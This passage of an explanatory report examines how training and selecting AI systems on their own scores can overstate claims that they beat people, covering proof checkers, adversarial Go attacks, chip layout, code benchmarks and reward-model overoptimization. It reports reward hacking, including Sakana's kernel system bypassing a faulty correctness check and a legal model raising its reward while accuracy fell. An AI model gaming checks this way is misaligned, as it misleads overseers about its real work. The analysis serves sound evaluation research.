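6. What did the system score before the developers began to optimize for the metric, and was it already ahead of people?
7. After the last choice, what did the developers run again: the training, the outputs, the tasks or the grading?
8. Which of these questions does the paper leave open, and would its authors normally have mentioned the answer?

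## Deciding whether the reward is itself the goal

A paper may show that the developers trained on a score, selected outputs with it and reported it as their headline result. For some tasks this is not a problem. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind had trained the program to win at Go and then measured whether it did. The rules of Go determine the winner, so an independent grader who disagreed with them would have been wrong.

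When a score defines success, the error term E in M = Q + E is zero, so training on the score cannot make it differ from quality. The people compared with the AI have usually worked towards the same score too. Lee Sedol had been trying to win at Go since childhood, whereas the crowdworkers who captioned photographs for COCO had no reason to care about CIDEr, a metric for scoring captions.

The same argument applies to proofs that a proof checker accepts, programs that have to run faster, and Atari video games, where points define success (though the human scores there have their own problems). The argument is good, but people often apply it to any task that happens to have an automatic score.

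### Four conditions

Scoring a system on its own reward does no harm if:

1. **The score defines success.** Someone who wanted the task done would accept any high-scoring result, however the system reached it.
2. **The checker is sound.** It never accepts an output that fails the definition.
3. **The result holds on fresh instances.** These can be new tasks, inputs or opponents. A claim about a single result, such as a proof of one theorem, doesn't need them.
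4. **The claim goes no further than the score.** A program that wins at Go has shown that it wins at Go, against the kinds of opponent it has faced.

Soundness matters most on hard tasks, where correct outputs are rare. Suppose that a share s of a system's candidates are correct, and that the checker accepts all of those along with a share f of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is

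s / (s + (1 − s)f).

If one candidate in 10,000 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 1,000, only about 9% of the accepted candidates are correct. If the checker never accepts a bad candidate, all of the accepted candidates are correct, however many attempts failed first. Best-of-n selection is therefore harmless with a perfectly sound checker but risky with one that accepts bad candidates even rarely. This calculation also treats the rate of wrong acceptances as fixed, but training a system on the checker's verdicts can raise it.

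### Formal proofs

Formal proof comes closest to meeting all four conditions. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in a formal language, and a program checks each step against fixed logical rules. A small core of the program makes the final check, so a bug elsewhere in the software shouldn't let an invalid proof through.

The core could still contain a bug, the formal statement could differ from the theorem mathematicians had in mind, or the proof could rely on an extra assumption. People can check the statement and the list of assumptions without reading the proof, which may be far longer.

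Several results from late 2026 passed this kind of check. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean verified the proof, and optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts described the result in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). The same day OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform needs in the standard linear-circuit model. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) reports that this result also has a Lean proof. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the mathematics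 blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal model found the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

These results are valid whether or not the companies had trained their models on proof checkers' verdicts. The human baseline needs little discussion because mathematicians had worked on the problems for years without solving them. The claim "AI proved this before any person did" is true, and the checker's acceptance is enough to support it.

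"AI is better than mathematicians at proving theorems" is a broader claim. Testing it would require a set of problems fixed in advance and a record of both failures and successes, but companies mostly announce successes. They can also be slow to explain their methods. In 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but the company took more than a year to publish the methods in a journal, as the mathematician Jim Portegies points out in Scientific American. Although the delay doesn't affect the validity of the proofs, it makes it harder to find out how many attempts and how much computing a system needed, which matters for a claim about ability.

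On 11 September 2026, before these results appeared, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published a more basic objection in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also said that AI companies were harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

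This view of mathematics predates current AI systems. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to William Thurston, a Fields medallist who preferred to ask how mathematicians advance human understanding instead of how they prove theorems. *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026) likewise calls expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics.

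The medallists' objection is about what the proofs are evidence for, not whether they are correct. Checking a proof in Lean is enough if the goal is to find out whether a conjecture is true, but it measures only part of what matters if the goal is to help people understand why. A correct proof can help a great deal with that, since mathematicians then know which answer to explain, and a five-page counterexample is short enough to study. But Lean would also accept a correct proof that nobody could follow. A count of solved problems is therefore good evidence that AI can prove theorems, but much weaker evidence that it does a mathematician's job better than a mathematician.

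### Go and unfamiliar opponents

In Go, the score defines success because the rules determine who wins. The difficulty is knowing whether a system will do as well in new games, including against new opponents. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself, so its training opponents shared its habits.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The adversary is not a strong Go player, and it wins by provoking serious blunders. In its best-known attack, it gets KataGo to surround a group of stones, then encircles the surrounding stones. KataGo fails to recognize that those stones are in danger until it is too late to save them.

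The attack also worked against other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could carry it out unaided. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of Wang's team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, as the *Financial Times* reported in February 2023.

Defending against the attack has proved hard. Wang and colleagues found that the weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each one:

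| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-built examples of the attack | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new adversaries | 81% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

These defences did stop some of the older attacks, but most of the reliable new ones were variations on the same encircling trick.

The reward was sound here, because the encircling attack wins under the ordinary rules of Go. KataGo's training had not prepared it for opponents who play that way. It still beats professionals who play normally, but the claim that it plays better than people whatever they do is false, since a person who knew the attack beat it almost every time. The distinction matters mainly where opponents are free to search for weaknesses.

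### Program speed

Speed seems an ideal reward. If a new program gives the same answers as the old one, then

speedup = old running time / new running time,

and a bigger number is better. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write and repeatedly revise *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on graphics chips. Sakana reported kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a machine learning library built largely by human engineers.

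Outside users soon re-ran some of the published kernels. One with a reported speedup of about 150 times was actually roughly three times slower than PyTorch, so the reported figure was about 450 times too high.

The fault was in the *test harness*, the code that checks and times each kernel. It computed the correct answer with PyTorch, ran the new kernel and compared the two outputs. But the kernel could receive memory that still held PyTorch's answer, so a kernel that skipped most of the work could appear correct. When a user ran the kernel first and PyTorch second, the kernel failed.

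Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in a number of cases and exploited other faults in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, strengthened the harness and promised to revise the paper and its results.

Sakana's system kept the fastest kernels that passed. A kernel that skips the calculation is faster than any that performs it, so selecting for speed would favour such a kernel as soon as one appeared. A fault in only a few candidates could therefore affect many of the kernels selected. For the same reason, the largest speedups in a paper are the ones most worth re-running.

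Newer benchmarks measure more carefully. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can speed up whole applications, times the original and modified programs alternately in the same private environment, so that a temporary slowdown of the machine affects both. It checks outputs against scientific tolerances and requires features such as recovery from a saved checkpoint to keep working. Its developers dropped three candidate tasks that they couldn't score properly, including one with no usable speed baseline and another with an unresolved timing problem. Precautions like these make a speedup good evidence on the reward itself, because even an apparently objective number can be wrong by orders of magnitude without them.

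### The AlphaChip dispute

Chip layout has many numerical scores but no single one that defines success. A section of a chip, called a block, contains large components known as *macros*, mostly memory, and a great many small logic cells. Designers want a layout that makes the chip fast, small and economical with power. Measuring those qualities means running slow design software, so Google's researchers trained a system on a quick estimate called the proxy cost. The reward was

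R = −(W + λC + γD),

where W estimates the length of the wiring, C its congestion and D how densely the components are packed, and the weights λ and γ set the balance. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other factors that affect quality, including power delivery, electrical characteristics and the clearance around each macro. It argues for learning the reward from experts' layouts instead. That might capture more of what experts care about, but a high score would then partly mean "resembles expert work", which is an awkward basis for claiming to surpass experts.

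In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Nature, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues claimed that their method, later named AlphaChip, took under six hours to produce layouts that were better than or comparable to those of human experts on all key metrics, including power, performance and area.

The comparison with experts was less circular than it might seem, because Google's team ran the layouts through commercial design software and compared the resulting timing, area and power rather than the proxy costs used as the reward.

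*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an earlier preprint on the method, did use the reward in a different comparison. It compared the method with simulated annealing, an older technique that makes random changes and accepts fewer and fewer harmful ones as it runs. Both methods minimized the same cost function, and the preprint reports the run with the lowest value. This was a reasonable way to compare optimizers, provided that each was well tuned, because both could optimize the score directly.

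Critics disputed both the tuning and the proxy. In *Stronger Baselines* (2022), a separate group at Google reported that a better version of simulated annealing outperformed reinforcement learning. For *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a team at the University of California San Diego rebuilt undisclosed parts of the method, tested it on public chip designs and compared it with simulated annealing, human layouts and a commercial tool from Cadence. Igor Markov, a researcher at the chip-design software company Synopsys, drew on both studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) and concluded that the method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software.

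Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google's side in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). Their main complaint was that the San Diego team had not pre-trained the system on other chip blocks, although learning from earlier blocks was central to the method.

| Issue | Google's side | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with experts | Wiring 3.2% shorter on 10 blocks of one Google AI chip and 6.2% shorter on 25 blocks of a later one | Behind human designers on public test cases |
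| Running time | Under six hours, after pre-training | About 32 hours on one open processor design, against about 3 minutes for Cadence's tool |
| Proxy cost | Correlates weakly but positively with almost all the final measurements | Correlates too poorly to separate one good layout from another |
| Fairness of the tests | The re-test used no pre-training, one-twentieth as many data-collecting processes and half as many graphics chips | The original chip blocks are proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the original comparison |

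Nature investigated the paper and in 2024 published an addendum, leaving the paper in place.

Google's complaint about pre-training is serious because a test that omits a central part of a method can't show that the full method fails. But the critics are right that a comparison on private chip blocks, with layouts by unnamed engineers, is hard for outsiders to assess. The wiring figures in the table are also weaker evidence than they seem, because wire length is one of the three things the reward estimates. Google's decision to manufacture chips with these layouts is better evidence of quality, because its engineers also had to accept the resulting power and timing. It shows that the layouts were good enough for production. Whether the method beats experts in general, or the best alternative software, remains unsettled.

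### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests, which appear to check whether a change to a program is correct, have become a standard reward for training models to write code. But a software project usually needs changes that its maintainers will accept, and the tests cover only part of that.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers knew that some changes came from people and some from AI systems, but METR didn't tell them which.

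The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this human rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The reference rate matters because a reader who expected maintainers to accept every good change would blame the models for disagreements that also occur with human work.

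Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or didn't fix the original problem. The style rejections show that the tests measure only part of what maintainers want, and the functional failures show that the tests don't reliably check even whether the code works.

METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates involve some extrapolation because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length.

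METR doesn't present this as a contest between AI and people. Each model submitted one attempt without feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the human changes, since their projects had merged them. In a 2025 comparison, METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The 2026 version is more reliable because it used real maintainers, more tasks and a human reference rate.

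Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that developers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one of them.

The 24-point gap may not apply to current models. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 passed 97% of SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. METR's *Notes* list no newer maintainer review as of mid-November 2026. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that turns maintainers' judgement into explicit criteria, gives a rough indication. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on FrontierCode's widest set of tasks, according to Hyrax (2026), a company blog. The tasks and models differ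 from METR's, so the score doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed, but it suggests that meeting maintainers' standards remained harder than passing SWE-bench's tests.

Some research tasks have no tests to pass. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added such tasks to its time-horizon suite in November 2026. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Success on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to success on tasks like these, which may have to be judged by what happens when people use the result.

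### Scientific programs and hidden tests

A result from December 2026 meets more of the conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). The model started each task with a working program and had up to 12 hours to improve it using development data. It won a task if its program then scored higher than the expert's on hidden test cases, and it won by more than five points on 72 tasks. EconoTimes doesn't name the benchmark or the team behind it, so readers can't easily look up who the experts were or how the scoring worked.

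The hidden cases are the main strength of this design. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for long engineering tasks, found that every model tested would score higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. Some of that difference is intentional, because the hidden cases in certain tasks are of a different kind. But grading on the visible cases would have changed the rankings, because the models that fitted those cases most closely would have gained the most.

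*How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) describes a simple way to keep held-out cases from influencing the choice of program. The final program is chosen using only development data, then frozen along with its settings and build commands before it runs on the held-out cases.

Each model ran once per task, so the result on any single task is uncertain, but luck partly evens out across 100 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of similar problems, the 95% interval around 86% would run from about 78% to 91%. Claude's lead over the expert programs on this kind of task is therefore unlikely to be due to which tasks were included. The time limit also matters, since *OWE-Bench* found that the order of the models changed with the time allowed.

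A similar comparison gave a lower figure. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) mostly grades agents against code released with computer science papers. For each task, the benchmark's developers remove the code that implements the paper's main contribution and ask an agent to write something better. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of 48 tasks, or 58%. The benchmark scores each change while the agent is still working, so if the agent sees those scores, they are development scores as well as results. The two comparisons also differ in their tasks and time limits, so the gap between 86% and 58% is not a reliable measure of the effect of hidden tests.

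In both benchmarks, the human score comes from a program that was already finished. The experts may not have been aiming for the highest possible score, and they didn't get another 12 hours to improve their work after seeing how it would be graded. The December result supports the claim that Claude Opus 5.5, given a working program and half a day, can usually produce one that outscores an expert's existing solution on new cases. It is not evidence that the model is a better scientist. EconoTimes points out that the tasks didn't involve physical experiments, new data collection or results that people had to judge.

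## Estimating how much of the lead comes from selection

When developers keep the best-scoring of many candidates, the winner's score usually overstates its quality. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. A candidate can come first because it is good or because random error raised its score, and for most winners both are true. The size of the overstatement depends mainly on the number of candidates and the noise in the score, so a reader can often estimate it from the paper.

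### When no candidate is better

Take the earlier equation M = Q + E, in which a score is quality plus error. Suppose that n candidates are all equally good, and that their errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The differences between their scores are then pure luck. On average, the best score exceeds the true quality by

σ × a(n),

where a(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The largest draw falls below x only if all n draws do, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ, where Φ(x) is the chance that one draw falls below x. Differentiating gives the density of the largest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

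a(n) = ∫ x · n φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the bell curve itself. The values grow slowly:

| Candidates scored | a(n) | Expected number of accepted "improvements" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 8.8 |

For example, a system that passes half of 500 pass-or-fail tasks has a score with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The highest-scoring of 100 such systems would appear 5.6 points better than it is.

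The last column applies to systems that improve themselves step by step. In their audit of recursive self-improvement, Chen and colleagues worked out what such a loop would report if it never found a real improvement. The loop scores its starting system and 99 useless proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever it outscores the current version. The i-th system scored is accepted only if its score is the highest so far. Since all the systems are equally good, each of the first i is equally likely to hold that position, so the chance is 1/i. The expected number of acceptances is

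1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

A chart of this run would show about four upward steps and a final gain of 2.51σ, although the system had not improved. On a separate test with unbiased errors, the expected gain would be zero.

The 4.2 depends on the errors being independent and coming from the same continuous distribution, and on the loop accepting any higher score. The 2.51 also requires normally distributed errors. Candidates usually take the same test, so an easy set of tasks raises all their scores. If every pair of errors has correlation c, the expected gain shrinks to σ√(1 − c) × a(n). A correlation of 0.75 would halve the 5.6 points in the example. With perfectly correlated errors, the loop would accept nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the calculation as a reference point, not as a limit on what real loops can do.

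### When the score is partly valid

Usually some candidates really are better than others, so part of the gain is real. If the expected quality of a candidate rises in a straight line with its score, then

expected true gain = ρ × (s_Q / s_M) × apparent gain,

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates, and s_Q and s_M are the standard deviations of quality and score. When the two spreads are equal, the real share of the gain is simply ρ.

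Assuming equal spreads is fairly generous, because it requires the scorer to mark good candidates somewhat too low and bad ones somewhat too high. If the error is unrelated to quality, it widens the spread of the scores, and the real share falls to ρ². *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives this second case in the equivalent form Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). With a correlation of 0.3, 30% of the gain is real under the first assumption and 9% under the second. The share can be larger than ρ if the scorer compresses its scores towards the average, as models trained to predict ratings often do.

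CycleResearcher, the paper-writing system, shows how much this matters. Its average score from its own grader rose from 5.36 to 7.02 when the grader picked the best of 100 papers. If the scores were normally distributed, a rise of 1.66 implies a spread of 1.66 / 2.51 ≈ 0.66 points among the candidates. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the grader's scores correlate at 0.3 with true quality:

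| Assumption | Real gain | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | 0.50 | 5.86 |
| Error unrelated to quality | 0.15 | 5.51 |

The same grader gave accepted conference papers an average of 5.69, so whether the selected papers come out ahead depends on which assumption is used. Weng and colleagues tested the grader on human submissions, but this estimate depends on the correlation among CycleResearcher's papers. That correlation is probably lower, because papers from one system vary less in quality than papers from thousands of researchers.

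Both corrected scores are still above the human experts' average of 4.8. This may be partly because the correction starts from 5.36, a score from the grader used to train the system, so it removes inflation from selection but not any inflation from training.

### When more selection makes the outputs worse

In the calculations so far, extra candidates never reduce expected quality as long as the correlation is positive. They add some quality and a larger amount of error. With overoptimization, quality falls while the score continues to rise.

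*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system produces one of three outputs. Two are common, with a probability of 49% each, and have qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third has a probability of 2%, a quality of only 0.4 and the highest reward, 0.64. Applying best-of-n selection to these numbers gives:

| Candidates | Expected reward | Expected quality |
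|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With four candidates, selection mostly picks the better of the two common outputs, but with 100, the rare bad output almost always appears at least once and gets selected. Before selection, reward and quality correlate at 0.88, so a developer who checked the reward on ordinary outputs would have found it excellent. The correlation formula fails here because the relation between score and quality reverses at the highest scores.

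### The curves that Gao and colleagues measured

Measuring overoptimization directly would require human ratings at many levels of optimization, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label which answer in each pair was better, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimized a language model against each smaller model, tracking the gold score during the optimization.

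They expressed the amount of optimization through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized system's outputs have shifted from the original system's. For best-of-n selection it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms. This gives 3.6 for n = 100 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

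- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization then reduces it. Under the best-of-n formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

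The gold score typically rose and then fell while the small reward model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data improved gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

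Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. They link α to the winner's curse, which reduces the real gain from the start but cannot turn it negative.

A reader can't use these formulas to correct a published score, because fitting α and β requires an independent measure of quality. But the curves do show that a rising reward is no evidence that quality is still rising. The experiment's main weakness is that its gold standard was itself a model, so the curves don't capture any difference between what that model rewards and what people want.

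### What later work confirms and revises

The basic pattern also appears in training on preference pairs, the method behind CycleResearcher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fits such systems well. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in the gold score.

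In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to determine. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n selection with up to 8,192 candidates. The peak gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. In some settings a plain logarithm fitted just as well, but both forms imply that collecting more preferences is a slow way to postpone overoptimization. This study, too, used a model as its gold standard.

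Quality may not always fall eventually, despite what the early curves suggested. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as "inevitable" for a broad class of selection methods. But *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that for best-of-n, the outcome depends on how often the score makes very large errors. If the errors are unrelated to quality and follow a normal distribution, quality keeps improving as n grows. If large errors are somewhat more common (a Laplace distribution), quality levels off. If they are much more common, the top-scoring candidates are eventually no better than average. Even with normal errors, quality can fall below average if the score is noisiest for the worst candidates.

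Gui and colleagues then tested 65 combinations of task and reward model on real data, with 32 answers per question, and found that declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. They also generated 256 answers per problem for a set of mathematics problems and found no clear decline when the reward model saw both question and answer. When one reward model saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at the best of 4 and was six points lower at the best of 256.

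This is good news for developers who pick from a few dozen candidates. But a pool of 32 is too small to reliably reveal a defect that affects one answer in a thousand. The tasks were also checkable, so the result may not carry over to essays or research papers.

Reinforcement learning can start to reduce accuracy much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal reasoning whose reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007, far less than best-of-2 selection produces. By the end of the run, accuracy on a larger held-out set had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. A small KL divergence therefore doesn't rule out this problem. Gao and colleagues had already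 cautioned against using KL divergence to compare different methods, because they found that reinforcement learning produces a far larger one than best-of-n does.

Developers can slow the decline by periodically retraining the reward model on new human feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting a run into k such rounds adds βd log k to the final quality, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four.

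### Removing the winner's curse

The simplest remedy is to score the winner again on data that wasn't used to choose it. The winner's luck doesn't carry over, so the new score is lower on average. If the new score's errors are unbiased, it is also correct on average.

A re-test needs to replace whatever the luck came from. Ma and colleagues retrained their robots from scratch because a single training run is partly random. If the luck came from an easy set of tasks, the re-test needs new tasks. But new tasks won't help if the scorer consistently overrates a certain style, because the same scorer will do so again.

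Developers can also measure the spurious gain with a *null control*, which Chen and colleagues recommend. They run the whole procedure again with shuffled feedback, or with proposals that cannot help, and see how much the development score still rises. If the real run gained eight points and the null run gained five, most of the reported gain could be noise. This doubles the work, and it doesn't detect overoptimization, because a system with shuffled feedback can't learn what the scorer overrates.

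### Limiting what a test set reveals

Fresh data runs out, and most developers test many versions on the same tasks. Each result influences the next version, so the system gradually adapts to that test set.

Selection can raise a leaderboard score even when the entrant has learned nothing about the task. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competitions like those hosted by Kaggle, where entrants submit yes-or-no predictions and see their scores. The attacker submits sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 400 submissions and 4,000 test labels, the vote would be right about 57% of the time on those labels and 50% on any others. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n the number of test labels.

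In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* that makes such adaptation harder. For each version, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the test data. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals very little about the test set. Otherwise it returns the test score with random noise added. The guarantee holds for only a limited number of these disagreements. Blum and Hardt also explain that, under a standard assumption, no efficient method can use a test set of n examples to accurately answer more than about n² questions when each question may depend on earlier answers.

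Blum and Hardt avoid that limit by revealing fewer new scores. Their method, the Ladder, reports a new score only when a submission beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error is on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so extra submissions add little error. A simulated attack on 4,000 labels badly biased the ordinary leaderboard but biased the Ladder only slightly. The Ladder is weaker against people with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

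*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to self-improving systems. Under its method, REUSE, the system learns only whether each change was accepted, and the evidence required for acceptance increases as the run goes on. In the test, a system tried to improve a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, with up to eight proposals per round. Under existing acceptance rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes did not help on separate data. REUSE accepted no such changes and reached about the same final accuracy as the best of the other methods. Its guarantee covers performance on new tasks as measured by the same score, so it offers no protection if that score is a poor measure of quality.

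### Why reuse has done less damage than theory allows

The same experiment also supports ordinary practice. Although many accepted changes were useless, none of the methods overstated its final improvement by more than half a percentage point, out of total improvements of roughly 2 to 7 points. If 1,600 candidate classifiers were each right 85% of the time and made independent errors, picking the best on 2,000 test examples would produce a false gain of about 2.7 points. The real inflation was probably smaller because the candidates made many of the same mistakes and some really were better.

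Studies of heavily used benchmarks give similar evidence. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) summarizes the two best known. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped noticeably, but systems that did better on the old tests generally did better on the new ones. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

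For comparisons with people, the drop in accuracy matters more than the stable rankings. Recht and colleagues' results suggest that overfitting was not the main cause of the drop, but people may not lose the same number of points on a new test set. A narrow lead over a human baseline could therefore disappear even if the systems keep the same ranking.

Researchers have offered several explanations for the mild overfitting. Competing models tend to make similar predictions, which reduces the number of distinct candidates. Tasks with many possible answers are harder to overfit than yes-or-no tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for details of a particular test set.

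They tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. A second agent received the training data and a summary of at most 32 tokens (short pieces of text), but had no access to the validation set that had guided the first. It came close to or exceeded the first agent's performance in 38 of 41 cases. Agents told only whether each attempt beat their previous best did as well as those that saw full scores.

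The reassuring result depended on how the agents worked. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data. Summaries of up to 128 tokens exposed the problem, because the second agent failed to reproduce the score in each of these 38 cases but in only 6 of the other 64.

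Most of this evidence comes from tasks with known correct answers, where the risk is overfitting to a particular sample of questions. It provides little information about reward models and model judges, which can repeat the same error on every new question.

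## Re-testing with fresh tasks and independent graders

Re-testing on new tasks corrects for luck in a winning score but not for the grader's bias, so a convincing automatic re-test needs both held-out tasks and an independent grader. Developers can set some tasks aside, and readers can usually check whether they did. Showing that two graders make unrelated errors is much harder, and many researchers don't try.

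Chen and colleagues' audit of recursive self-improvement includes MASS, a system in which a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimizer. Two external judges graded the results, but one had also generated the synthetic tasks. The judges reported gains, while results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat.

### A test set that guided the search

Anthropic has published two studies in which AI agents doing safety research outscored people. The meaning of each result depends on how the researchers used their test tasks.

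In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents an open research problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels available come from a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Success has a simple measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − weak teacher's score)

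A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

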